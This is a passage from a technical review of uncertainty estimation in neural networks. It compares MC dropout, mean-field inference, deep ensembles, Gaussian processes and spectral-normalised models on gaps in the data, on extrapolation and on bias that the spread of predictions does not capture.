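The version with independent weights is less certain at the observations than in the gap. It can fit the data only by reducing the variance of every weight, which also removes the spread of predictions in the gap.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation in an earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained one-layer ReLU networks on two clusters of points from a noisy sine wave and treated the weights in three ways. The variance was convex with independent distributions for all the weights, or for only the output weights. It increased in the gap when the first-layer weights were fixed and the output weights had an exact posterior, including correlations, so correlations in the output layer alone were enough to produce the increase.

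### The approximation or the network?

A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian linear regression has one, because data on both sides of a gap leave a straight line little room to vary inside it. The theorems would not indicate a problem if the exact posterior of a one-layer ReLU network behaved the same way.

Foong, Burt and colleagues tested this with two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space and networks of 50 hidden units. They compared MC dropout and the mean-field approximation with two references for the exact posterior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network and the Gaussian process that the network becomes at infinite width. The two references gave almost the same results, with much larger variance between the clusters than near them. With MC dropout and the mean-field approximation, the variance was as low between the clusters as at the data. Since the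 network and prior allow the variance to increase between the clusters, the approximations must have prevented it.

### Consequences on real data

Test sets drawn at random from the same data as the training set rarely reveal this problem. Foong, Li and colleagues therefore built "gap splits" from standard regression datasets. They sorted the examples by one input variable, kept the middle third for testing and trained on the outer two thirds, then repeated this for every input variable. On data about energy use in buildings and about naval propulsion plants, mean-field networks did about as badly as networks with no model uncertainty. The average log-likelihood of the networks with no model uncertainty was dozens or hundreds of units worse than that of the linearised Laplace approximation, which keeps the correlations between weights. On random splits, the mean-field networks had been among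 the best. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reports the same failure on the gap splits of the naval data.

Poor uncertainty in gaps also affects active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it will learn from. Foong, Burt and colleagues used the naval data, which have 14 input variables and 11,934 examples. Most of the variation lies along one direction, so many examples lie roughly between others. Each model started with five random examples. It then added the example with the highest predictive variance and trained again, 50 times in all. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs, for outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

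| Method | Choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP | by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite-width GP | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout | by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Mean-field network | by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
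| Mean-field network | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Compared with choosing data points at random, choosing them by variance cut the GP's error to about a third. In networks with one hidden layer, it tripled the error of MC dropout and increased the mean-field network's error sixfold. The mean-field network's error was close to 1, which is what a model would get by always predicting the average.

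The mean-field network failed in the way the theorem suggests. The examples form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the network selected none from the closest clusters while sampling the outer ones too often. MC dropout also missed many clusters, but it did so because its uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled many times. The complaint that dropout's spread does not shrink with more data refers to this behaviour. The dropout results therefore reflect this fault as well as the effect of gaps.

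### What more layers can and cannot do

In principle, a second hidden layer removes these limits. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at the same time, as closely as desired, on a bounded region. This holds for independent Gaussian weights and for MC dropout at any rate between 0 and 1.

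For Gaussian weights, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The first layers have almost no randomness and can approximate any continuous function. One unit outputs the desired mean, up to a constant, and has a fixed output weight of 1. The other outputs the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the desired variance without changing the mean.

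The two-point example shows how dropout can do something similar. Let the first hidden layer compute |x|, with so many copies of each unit that dropping some of them makes almost no difference. A unit in the second layer can then compute max(0, 1 − |x|), which is positive only inside the gap. No first-layer unit can be positive only there, because each is active on a whole half-line. Suppose the second-layer unit contributes an average of 1.11 at x = 0, with a dropout rate of 0.1. Switching it on and off produces a spread of 0.37 at x = 0, as in the exact posterior for a very wide ReLU network, and no spread at the observations. Further units, again in many copies, can bring the average prediction back to 1.

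Such a unit outputs zero at both observations, so the data have no effect on its output weight, and the usual weight penalty pulls that weight towards zero. The spread is proportional to the weight, so it shrinks towards zero too. In an exact posterior, by contrast, an output weight that the data do not constrain keeps its prior variance.

Foong, Burt and colleagues found a similar loss in practice. They started variational training of deep networks from weights whose predictions closely matched the mean and variance of a reference that widened in the gap, and training removed the widening. In another test, they compared the spread of the infinite-width GP with that of MC dropout and the mean-field network at 300 points on the line through the two clusters. Between the clusters, the GP's spread was often ten times as large as that of either approximation, and adding layers did not reduce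 the difference.

The guarantee also requires that dropout not be applied to the inputs. Suppose a network has a single input x, and dropout sets it to zero with some fixed probability. Whenever that happens, the distribution of outputs is the same for every x. The network therefore cannot give correct predictions with almost no uncertainty at two points whose correct outputs differ, however many layers it has.

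Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, is more optimistic about depth. The thesis compares mean-field networks with one and three hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on two clusters of 750 points from a noisy sine curve. The clusters lie between −2 and −1.4 and between 1 and 1.8. The one-layer network's predictive uncertainty hardly increased between the clusters. The three-layer network's uncertainty increased substantially there, though less than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

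This does not contradict the theorems, and differences in set-up may explain the different results for deep networks. Farquhar tried a range of settings for the balance between prior and data, while Foong, Burt and colleagues kept the standard balance and used smaller networks. As Farquhar notes, the experiment shows only that some deep networks perform well. It also used Gaussian weights, so it provides no direct evidence about dropout.

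Farquhar also strengthens the theorem for two hidden layers, showing that independent weights can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance. But the construction may need extremely wide layers and very small weight variances. The variational objective can penalise these heavily, so training may not produce such a network even if one exists.

The mean-field bound also becomes weak when there are many input variables. When the bound is extended from line segments to the inside of a box, it becomes the sum of the variances at all the corners. With ten input variables, a box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. The convexity result for dropout does not weaken in this way, but it applies only to points that lie between others, and few new points may lie there when there are many input variables.

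### Dropout against a GP and a sampled network

A recent test of deeper dropout networks comes from Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. Their test function was

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated the test with noise of 0.2.

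The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. One reference was a GP with a squared exponential kernel fitted by marginal likelihood. The other was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of smooth (tanh) units, whose weights were sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Both reference methods had low uncertainty near the data and much higher uncertainty in the gap and outside the range of the data. The dropout spread was almost the same everywhere. Adding training points improved the predictions of all three methods but did not widen the dropout spread in the gap. The dropout spread increased with the larger noise but remained almost flat.

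In a second test, the input was two-dimensional and the training points surrounded a circular hole. Inside the hole, the true function had rapid ripples that did not occur in the training data. Djupskås and colleagues chose the number of training points so that both methods fitted the data about equally well, which took 500 points for the GP and 10,000 for a dropout network with 124 units per layer. The GP's variance increased in the hole, while the dropout network's variance stayed constant even though its errors there were large.

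The convexity theorem does not apply to these networks because they have two hidden layers, and at this depth the uncertainty can in principle widen in a gap. The result supports the view that ordinary dropout training does not find solutions where it does. It is weaker evidence on the cause than the earlier comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because here the dropout network and the sampled network differed in their type of unit as well as their method of inference. The architectures were also small, and the settings stayed fixed after an initial search. Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

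### Combining several networks

The same experiments suggest that pooling the predictions of several networks can remedy this. When Djupskås and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting weights, the networks had similar, nearly flat spreads, but their average predictions differed. The pooled predictions had a spread that increased both in the gap and outside the data, much like the spreads of the GP and the sampled network.

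The law of total variance explains why. The pooled variance is the average dropout variance plus the variance of the networks' average predictions. Suppose every network has a dropout spread of 0.3 everywhere, and the standard deviation of their average predictions is 0.05 at the data and 0.6 in the gap. The pooled spread is then 0.30 at the data and 0.67 in the gap. All of the widening comes from disagreement between the networks, so the pooled model is a deep ensemble with an almost constant amount added by dropout. The shape was closer to the Bayesian references when the networks were trained without dropout. Pooling also requires several training runs, so it loses dropout's main advantage of needing only one.

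Deep ensembles avoid the convexity limit because training adjusts all the weights of a network together. If one network starts with a steeper slope, training compensates with its other weights until the function fits the data. The weights therefore vary jointly across the ensemble, as in the V-shaped example. Wilson and Izmailov's comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also supports this explanation.

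Ensemble members can still interpolate almost identically when the gap is narrow. In the table at the start of this section, reducing the distance between the observations from 2 to 1 lowers the ensemble's spread from 0.37 to 0.16. This can also happen when the members' starting functions are small or, like the straight lines in the earlier example, leave little variation in the gap after training.

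The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong curve. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues trained an ensemble on a cosine with a gap in the data. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was very high, so it must have made errors many times larger than the standard deviations it predicted. Most of this evidence comes from functions of one input, so it is unclear how reliably the uncertainty of practical ensembles grows in gaps when there are many inputs.

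### Repairing a single network

Since independence between units causes the convexity problem, correlated dropout noise should remove it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiply the units' outputs by Gaussian noise with an average of 1 and a learned covariance matrix S. For one hidden layer, with c(x) the vector of the units' average contributions to the output, the variance becomes

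Var f(x) = c(x)ᵀ S c(x)

If S is diagonal, this is again a sum of convex terms. Nonzero off-diagonal entries can make the noise cancel at the observations but not between them. To keep the computation manageable, the method starts with independent noise and applies a few learned reflections to correlate it. With one reflection, training took 1.25 to 1.86 times as long as for an ordinary network, depending on the architecture, much less than a standard deep ensemble needs.

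Nguyen and colleagues tested a one-layer network of 50 ReLU units, trained in this way, on two clusters of data. The spread of its predictions widened in the gap between the clusters, which ordinary dropout cannot do. They show this in a single plot, do not compare the size of the spread with an exact posterior, and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, avoid the problem by using a neural network for the mean prediction and a sparse Gaussian process with inducing points for the variance. The network's weights do not enter the variance formula, so independence between weights cannot restrict the variance. They report that the gap problem does not occur, and in their one-dimensional examples the uncertainty widens wherever data are missing. How much it widens depends on the kernel's length scales and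 the inducing points, as in any sparse GP.

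## Beyond the edge of the data: distance and disagreement

Haußmann and colleagues trained four kinds of model on data from one interval of a curve. Inside the interval, the models had similar accuracy and similar uncertainty bands. Outside it they diverged, each following its own built-in assumptions. The same happens in the running example, which has outputs of 1 at x = −1 and x = +1:

| | Spread at x = 3 | Spread at x = 10 | Spread at x = 100 |
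|---|---|---|---|
| GP, squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble of very wide ReLU networks | 1.27 | 5.8 | 63 |
| MC dropout, two-unit network with p = 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 30 |

As inputs move away from the training data, the spread of a Gaussian process's predictions levels off at its prior value. The spread for deep ensembles and MC dropout keeps growing, and far from the data it grows in proportion to the distance.

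### Plateaus and straight lines

The GP's spread levels off because a distant query has almost no covariance with the training inputs. At x = 5, the two observations already reduce the prior variance by less than a millionth.

The output of any ReLU network with finitely many units eventually follows a straight line, f(t) = α + βt, as the input tv moves outward from the origin in a fixed direction v. A unit in the first layer returns max(0, t(w·v) + b), where w holds its weights and b is its offset. Once t is larger than |b|/|w·v|, the sum t(w·v) + b keeps the same sign, so the unit returns either zero or a straight line in t. The next layer then receives only straight lines, so its units settle in the same way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that trained two-layer networks approach such a line quickly outside the training range when the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays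 constant. In its experiments, networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way.

Each member of an ensemble has its own α and β, so the variance far from the data is

Var f(t) = Var(α) + 2t Cov(α, β) + t² Var(β)

If the slopes differ, the last term dominates and the spread grows in proportion to t. If all the slopes are equal, only Var(α) remains and the spread is constant. The V-shaped candidates 1, |x| and 2 − |x| have slopes of 0, 1 and −1 on the right, so their spread is 0.82 at x = 0 and 81 at x = 100. If the last two are replaced with 1 + max(0, 1 − |x|) and 1 − max(0, 1 − |x|), which a ReLU network can also represent exactly, the spread at x = 0 is still 0.82, but all three functions equal 1 everywhere outside the gap.

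Trained networks can come close to this kind of agreement. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained an ensemble on a target that falls off as 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. For r outside the training range, the networks' disagreement was only 0.09 times their error.

In MC dropout, every mask leaves a smaller ReLU network, which also ends as a straight line. With one hidden layer, the variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions of the units. Far out, each contribution is a straight line with some slope s_k, so the spread approaches

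t × √(p/(1 − p) × Σ s_k²)

The spread depends on the squares of the slopes, so it can grow even where the average prediction is flat. In the two-unit network, the spread is a third of the average prediction at every x above zero, so the uncertainty relative to the prediction is the same at x = 1, where there is an observation, as at x = 100.

A growing spread may still be far too small. If the true function is x², the wide ensemble's error is 5.8 times its spread at x = 3, 17 times at x = 10 and 157 times at x = 100. The ensemble's members extrapolate in straight lines, so the spread between them grows roughly linearly while their error grows roughly quadratically. The corresponding ratios for the GP are 9, 100 and 10,000.

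Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace part of the problem to the finite number of bends. After the last bend, no new uncertainty about the slope can enter. They therefore add infinitely many ReLU units whose bends continue outward at even spacing. A unit that bends at c contributes in proportion to (x − c)² to the variance at x, so the total is proportional to

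∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The variance now grows as the cube of the distance, whereas a finite network's variance grows as the square. An engineer can add this term to an already trained network, because it is negligible near the origin if the inputs are centred and scaled. Kristiadi and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, where cubic growth is enough to remove all confidence far from the data. In regression, the standard deviation grows as x^1.5, which is still slower than the error grows when the true function is x².

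Networks with other types of unit extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks to fit x² on inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, grew roughly linearly on both sides and predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

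Bounded units also limit how much the predictions of an ensemble's members can differ, and their spread may even fall with distance from the training data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports such a fall in networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms. The networks' tanh units had saturated in the most extreme configurations, but saturation did not fully explain the effect. Rocha and colleagues also describe earlier findings on eight datasets, in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. If all members of an ensemble drift towards the same constant, their predictions move closer together.

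### Exact Bayesian inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning argue that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. In their thought experiment, a model contains only two possible functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. Once the data rule out h, the posterior has no uncertainty at any input, however far away. For instance, if the only candidates are the constants 1 and 3, a single noise-free observation of 1 settles the value at x = 1,000,000. This inference is correct, given the prior. Uncertainty far from the data exists only if the prior contains functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

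A GP with a squared exponential kernel has such a prior, and its variance roughly follows the density of the training inputs. Written as a sum over the training inputs x_i, the variance is

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ β_i k(x*, x_i)

where the β_i are the entries of K⁻¹k*. The first term is the same everywhere. The second adds a Gaussian bump at each training input, much as statisticians do when they estimate a density from a sample. If the training inputs are far apart and the prior variance is 1, K is close to the identity matrix and β_i is close to k(x*, x_i), which gives

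V(x*) ≈ 1 − Σ exp(−|x* − x_i|²/ℓ²)

D'Angelo and Henning summarise this loosely as a constant minus the input density. The comparison has limits because the weights β_i change with the query and because, without noise, a hundred observations at one input reduce the variance no more than one does, although the density there is a hundred times higher.

The kernels of ReLU networks break the link in two ways. First, the prior variance varies with x. For the network with one hidden layer in the running example, the starting kernel gives κ(x, x) = 1 + x², so the prior is more uncertain far from the origin, wherever the data lie. Second, the covariance can increase with distance. The value at x = 1 has a covariance of 2 with itself but 4.05 with the value at x = 3.

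The NTK has a similar property. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, notes that the features behind it change when all inputs shift by the same amount. Suppose we move the two observations from −1 and 1 to 9 and 11, and the query from 3 to 13. All the distances stay the same, and so does the GP's spread of 0.99, but the wide ensemble's spread falls from 1.27 to 0.17. Most of the ensemble's units bend near the origin, so its starting functions are almost straight lines between 9 and 13, and two observations nearly determine a straight line. Centring the inputs avoids this case, but the result still depends on a choice of origin that has nothing to do with the function.

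D'Angelo and Henning tested these ideas on training inputs from two Gaussian clusters. They treated the task as regression with Gaussian noise so that inference for infinitely wide networks would be exact. With a squared exponential kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the standard deviation followed the clusters much less closely. When they sampled the weights of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network, even at moderate widths. The problem therefore comes from the prior that the architecture creates, not from infinite width. These results are low-dimensional plots without a numerical score, so they show that the failure can occur but not how often it does in practice.

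A different activation function can restore the link. Let each hidden unit return cos(w·x + b), with Gaussian w and b. The covariance between two outputs depends on the average product of two cosines, and

cos A cos B = ½ cos(A − B) + ½ cos(A + B)

The offsets cancel in the first term because A − B = w·(x − x′). The average cosine of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance s² is exp(−s²/2), so this term becomes a squared exponential in the distance between x and x′. The second term depends on x + x′ and disappears away from the origin. In the experiment, the cosine network's uncertainty looked like the squared exponential GP's.

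Networks whose units are Gaussian bumps behaved similarly near the origin, but their uncertainty shrank farther out because the prior places few bumps there. In another test, changing the prior on a network's weights greatly changed its uncertainty, although the network fitted the data well under both priors.

### Should distance mean uncertainty?

So far, a high spread far from the data has looked like the right answer. Whether it is depends on what the data determine about the function, and in some models distance has little to do with that. Young analyses linear models with more weights than observations. If each weight has prior variance τ² and the observations are free of noise, the exact posterior variance at x is

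τ² |Px|²

where P removes from x every component along the training inputs. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single observation at (1, 0), which determines w₁ and says nothing about w₂. At (100, 0) the variance is zero, because the value there is exactly 100 times the observed one. At (1, 1), which is only one unit from the observation, the spread is τ. An ensemble of such models trained by gradient descent has the same pattern, with the variance of the starting weights in place of τ². If the world is linear, a method that became more uncertain towards (100, 0) would be wrong to do so.

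D'Angelo and Henning draw a general trade-off from cases like this. A prior must rule out most functions to generalise well, but it must keep many of them to give high uncertainty away from the data. They compared two GPs on data with a known periodic structure, one with a squared exponential kernel and the other with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had a log marginal likelihood of −23.5, against −27.6 for the squared exponential, and a mean squared test error of 0.014 ± 0.008, against 0.029 ± 0.016. But its GP also continued the pattern outside the data with low uncertainty, which made that uncertainty useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The reported ranges of the test errors overlap, but the argument does not depend on them, because any correct knowledge about how the function continues will reduce uncertainty in places without data.

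Rocha and colleagues built a test around this conflict in September 2026, using the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, within a quarter circle, and the queries lay in the same quarter between 2.2 and 4 units. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84, so anyone who knows that the function repeats can infer its values for u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 up to the outer limit of 16. These two bands contained 56.3% of the queries. The training data and the periodicity together do not determine the function's values at the remaining queries.

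The usual warning signs pointed the wrong way:

| Queries | Average distance to the nearest training point | Disagreement in an ensemble of six networks | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined by the data and the law | 1.16 | 0.78 | 4.43 |
| Not determined | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4.21 |

If we pick one determined query and one undetermined query at random, the determined one is farther from the data in 69% of cases and produces more disagreement in 67%. A detector based on distance would therefore tend to reject queries whose answers can be determined from the data.

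The direction of this result depends partly on the design. The bands alternate outward, and the test region happens to end with a determined one. If it had ended at a radius of 3.68, just before that last band, the average distances beyond the training region would have been about 0.83 and 0.79, and distance would have carried almost no information. A firmer conclusion is that no rule based on distance alone could have separated the bands.

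Only a model that has found the law can answer the determined queries. Rocha and colleagues found it with a program that searches combinations of given mathematical operations, and its error on those queries was about 10⁻¹⁶. The ensemble had not found the law, and its average error was above 4 on both groups, for a function that stays between −1 and 1. An engineer using the ensemble should have rejected all of these queries, so distance was a good criterion for that model. When sine was missing from its operations, the search program returned a wrong formula without warning, although a residual of 0.022 on the training data could have revealed the error.

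Uncertainty that grows with distance is still reasonable when nobody knows the law. If we assume only that the function's slope never exceeds some limit L in magnitude, which is a much weaker assumption than a periodic law, then an observation y₁ at distance d from a point confines the function's value there to the interval from y₁ − Ld to y₁ + Ld. This interval widens steadily with d. With L = 1, the running example allows values from 0 to 2 at x = 0 and from −1 to 3 at x = 3.

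In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it bounds the error and increases with distance from the training data. They want this property for applications such as autonomous navigation, where a model should behave conservatively in unfamiliar conditions. A confident error may cause a crash, which is worse than the delay that unnecessary caution may cause. They don't consider deep ensembles or MC dropout reliably distance-aware.

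Ataei and colleagues study networks built from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. They compute error bounds for each input variable separately, so the bounds can vanish where there are no data. For example, with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound also vanishes at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because each coordinate value appears in one of the training points. With m such points and n input variables, the bound can vanish at mⁿ points, only m of which are training points. Adding uncertainty according to the distance from the nearest training point removed most of the problem. The share of test locations at which uncertainty rose in the direction away from that point increased from about 85% to 98–99%, which matched a GP. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same measure to compare methods and does not treat it as a guarantee.

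The score measures only whether uncertainty rises with distance, so an uncertainty equal to a thousandth of the distance would score 100% and could still be far too small everywhere. Error also does not always rise with distance. When Grogan and colleagues trained turbulence models on one part of the input space and tested them on the rest, the largest errors were not at the farthest point. The uncertainty of every method except the deep ensemble varied simply with distance. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the trend in the errors better, but the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data.

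### Distance in many dimensions

With many input variables, it is unclear what "far from the data" means. Take two random points whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so its relative variation is √(2/d). This is 100% with two coordinates and 4.5% with 1,000, where nearly every pair of points is about 45 units apart. A squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 gives these pairs a correlation near 0, and one with ℓ = 45 gives them a correlation near 0.6. Neither kernel separates familiar from unfamiliar points. Real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the effect is milder in practice, but D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between variance and input density is likely to deteriorate badly as dimension increases.

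They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images and the labels −1 and 1 as regression targets. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, a category absent from training. Comparing these extremes does not show how often digits have higher uncertainty than clothing. An earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), cites other experiments in which Bayesian networks were often only slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than networks without model uncertainty.

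Raw distance can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model estimates the length of a crack from a photograph of a bridge. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while lengthening the crack changes only a few, even though only the longer crack changes the correct answer. A useful distance would reflect differences in what the images show, which pixels do not provide directly.

Deep kernel learning tries to learn such a distance. A neural network h, the feature extractor, turns each input into a shorter list of numbers, and a GP works on those features with the kernel k(h(x), h(x′)). Training adjusts the network and the kernel settings together, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. The GP's spread grows with distance from the training data in feature space, so an unfamiliar input gets a wide spread only if h places it far from the training inputs.

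Nothing in the training data forces h to map unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. In the running example, suppose the extractor learns h(x) = min(|x|, 1), which a small ReLU network can compute. Both observations then have the feature value 1, and so does the query at x = 3, so the GP treats all three as the same input and its spread at x = 3 is zero. At x = 0 the feature value is 0, and with ℓ = 1 the spread is 0.80. In this failure, called feature collapse, the extractor maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones, and the GP correctly calculates a low uncertainty from features that no longer distinguish them. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the result as overconfident predictions on new data.

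Maximizing the marginal likelihood can encourage collapse. Suppose training also fits the overall scale of the covariance matrix K. At the best scale, the term that measures fit, −½ yᵀK⁻¹y, equals −n/2, where n is the number of observations. Training can then improve only −½ log det K, which rises as the determinant falls. The determinant approaches zero as the features of two training inputs become identical, so the likelihood can be increased by moving the features of inputs with similar outputs closer together. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes this mechanism and reports that training one extractor on many related tasks did not reliably prevent collapse.

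Tighter features can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect even when they improve predictions. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a penalty that pulled images of the same class together in feature space. Classification accuracy improved, but the score for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is small and comes from classification, where losing the differences between images of the same class does little damage to predictions.

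The usual remedy restricts how much the extractor may compress or stretch distances. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies the idea to tissue images, states the condition as

L₁ |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ |x − x′|

with both limits positive. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. One way to meet the condition is to build the network from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches distances by more than a factor c below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, and the block satisfies the condition with L₁ = 1 − c and L₂ = 1 + c.

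Spectral normalisation limits c by rescaling each layer's weights during training to keep the spectral norm of its weight matrix below a chosen bound. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never stretch distances, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole correction. A Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) combines this extractor with a GP as the output layer. It needs one network and a single pass through the extractor, so it is much less demanding than an ensemble.

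The guarantee is often weak. Over ten blocks with c = 0.9, the limits multiply to 0.1¹⁰ and 1.9¹⁰, so the network may shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion or stretch it about 600 times. The image experiments in *probly* (2026) allow a spectral norm of up to 6, which is too large for the residual-block argument to give a positive lower limit. Layers that reduce the number of features are also a problem, because a linear map from 1,000 numbers to 100 always sends some different inputs to the same output.

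If the limits on h were tight enough to preserve input distances closely, distances between features would be as uninformative as distances between pixels, which is the problem that led to learned features. A useful extractor for the bridge photographs has to ignore the camera's position but keep the length of the crack. It must also keep differences that never mattered in training, such as a kind of damage that no training photograph shows, but the limits on h apply equally to all of these differences. Ataei and colleagues make the related point that SNGP is distance-aware only with respect to its learned features.

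SNGP can nevertheless work well on regression tasks. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* compared 17 methods on tabular data whose outputs came from known distributions over functions, so the correct uncertainty was known. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to it. Such tables have far fewer input variables than images, and their columns are often meaningful quantities, so distances between inputs are more informative to begin with.

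## Errors that the models share

The spread measures how far a method's candidate functions lie from their average. It does not measure the error of that average, so the candidates can agree closely and all be wrong, both in the middle of the training data and far from it.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a modeller could draw many training sets from the same source and train a model on each. Let f̂(x) be the prediction of one such model and f̄(x) the average prediction of them all. For a new measurement y = f(x) + ε,

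expected (y − f̂(x))² = σ²(x) + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + Var f̂(x)

The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. They come from writing the error as ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂), squaring it and averaging. The cross terms vanish because ε and f̄ − f̂ are independent and both average to zero.

For example, let the true function be x² and fit a straight line to 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The inputs are symmetric, so the line's value at x = 0 is simply the average of the 100 outputs. Over many training sets this value averages 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the correct value is 0. The expected squared error is

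0.01 + 0.1156 + 0.0001 = 0.126

The bias is 34 times the standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 but the bias is still 0.33, so more data reduce this model's uncertainty but hardly improve its accuracy.

### The argument that spread is incomplete

Jiménez and colleagues build their position paper on this identity. Their starting premise is that model uncertainty means the expected deviation of a prediction from the truth, whatever the cause. They distinguish five causes:

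| Source | What differs from what | Part of a deep ensemble's spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best function the model can represent, from the true function | No |
| Estimation bias | The average trained model, from the best one it can represent | No |
| Data uncertainty | Models trained on different samples of data | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Models trained from different random seeds | Yes |
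| Distributional uncertainty | Test conditions, from training conditions | Only if the networks happen to disagree there |

The straight line has approximation error because no line equals x². A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its approximation error is close to zero. Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimation bias remains even then. Training on finite data requires regularization, such as a weight penalty or early stopping, which makes the function smoother. This reduces the variance and increases the bias, so it can lower the reported uncertainty while moving the prediction away from the truth.

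The next premise is that no method can measure the bias from its own candidates, because that would require knowing f. The bias does have an effect on the output, but in the wrong place. For a fixed prediction f̂(x), the average Gaussian negative log-likelihood at x is, apart from a constant,

½ log s + [σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²] / (2s)

where s is the predicted noise variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))². The predicted noise therefore includes the squared error of the predicted mean. A straight line of value 0.34 at x = 0, paired with a flexible noise estimate, would report a noise variance of 0.126 there instead of 0.01.

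The total variance is then about right and the prediction intervals may have good coverage, but the division of that variance into noise and model uncertainty is wrong. An engineer who relied on the division would conclude that the scatter at x = 0 is irreducible, when a curved model would remove most of it. The noise estimate also makes up for a wrong mean only where there are training data to reveal the error, not in a gap. A network that follows its noisy training outputs too closely instead underestimates the noise, because its errors at those points are too small.

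Jiménez and colleagues add the premise that most methods capture only part of the variance. They conclude from these premises that current estimates of model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, and they recommend treating them as lower bounds.

### A function that is hard to fit and almost free of noise

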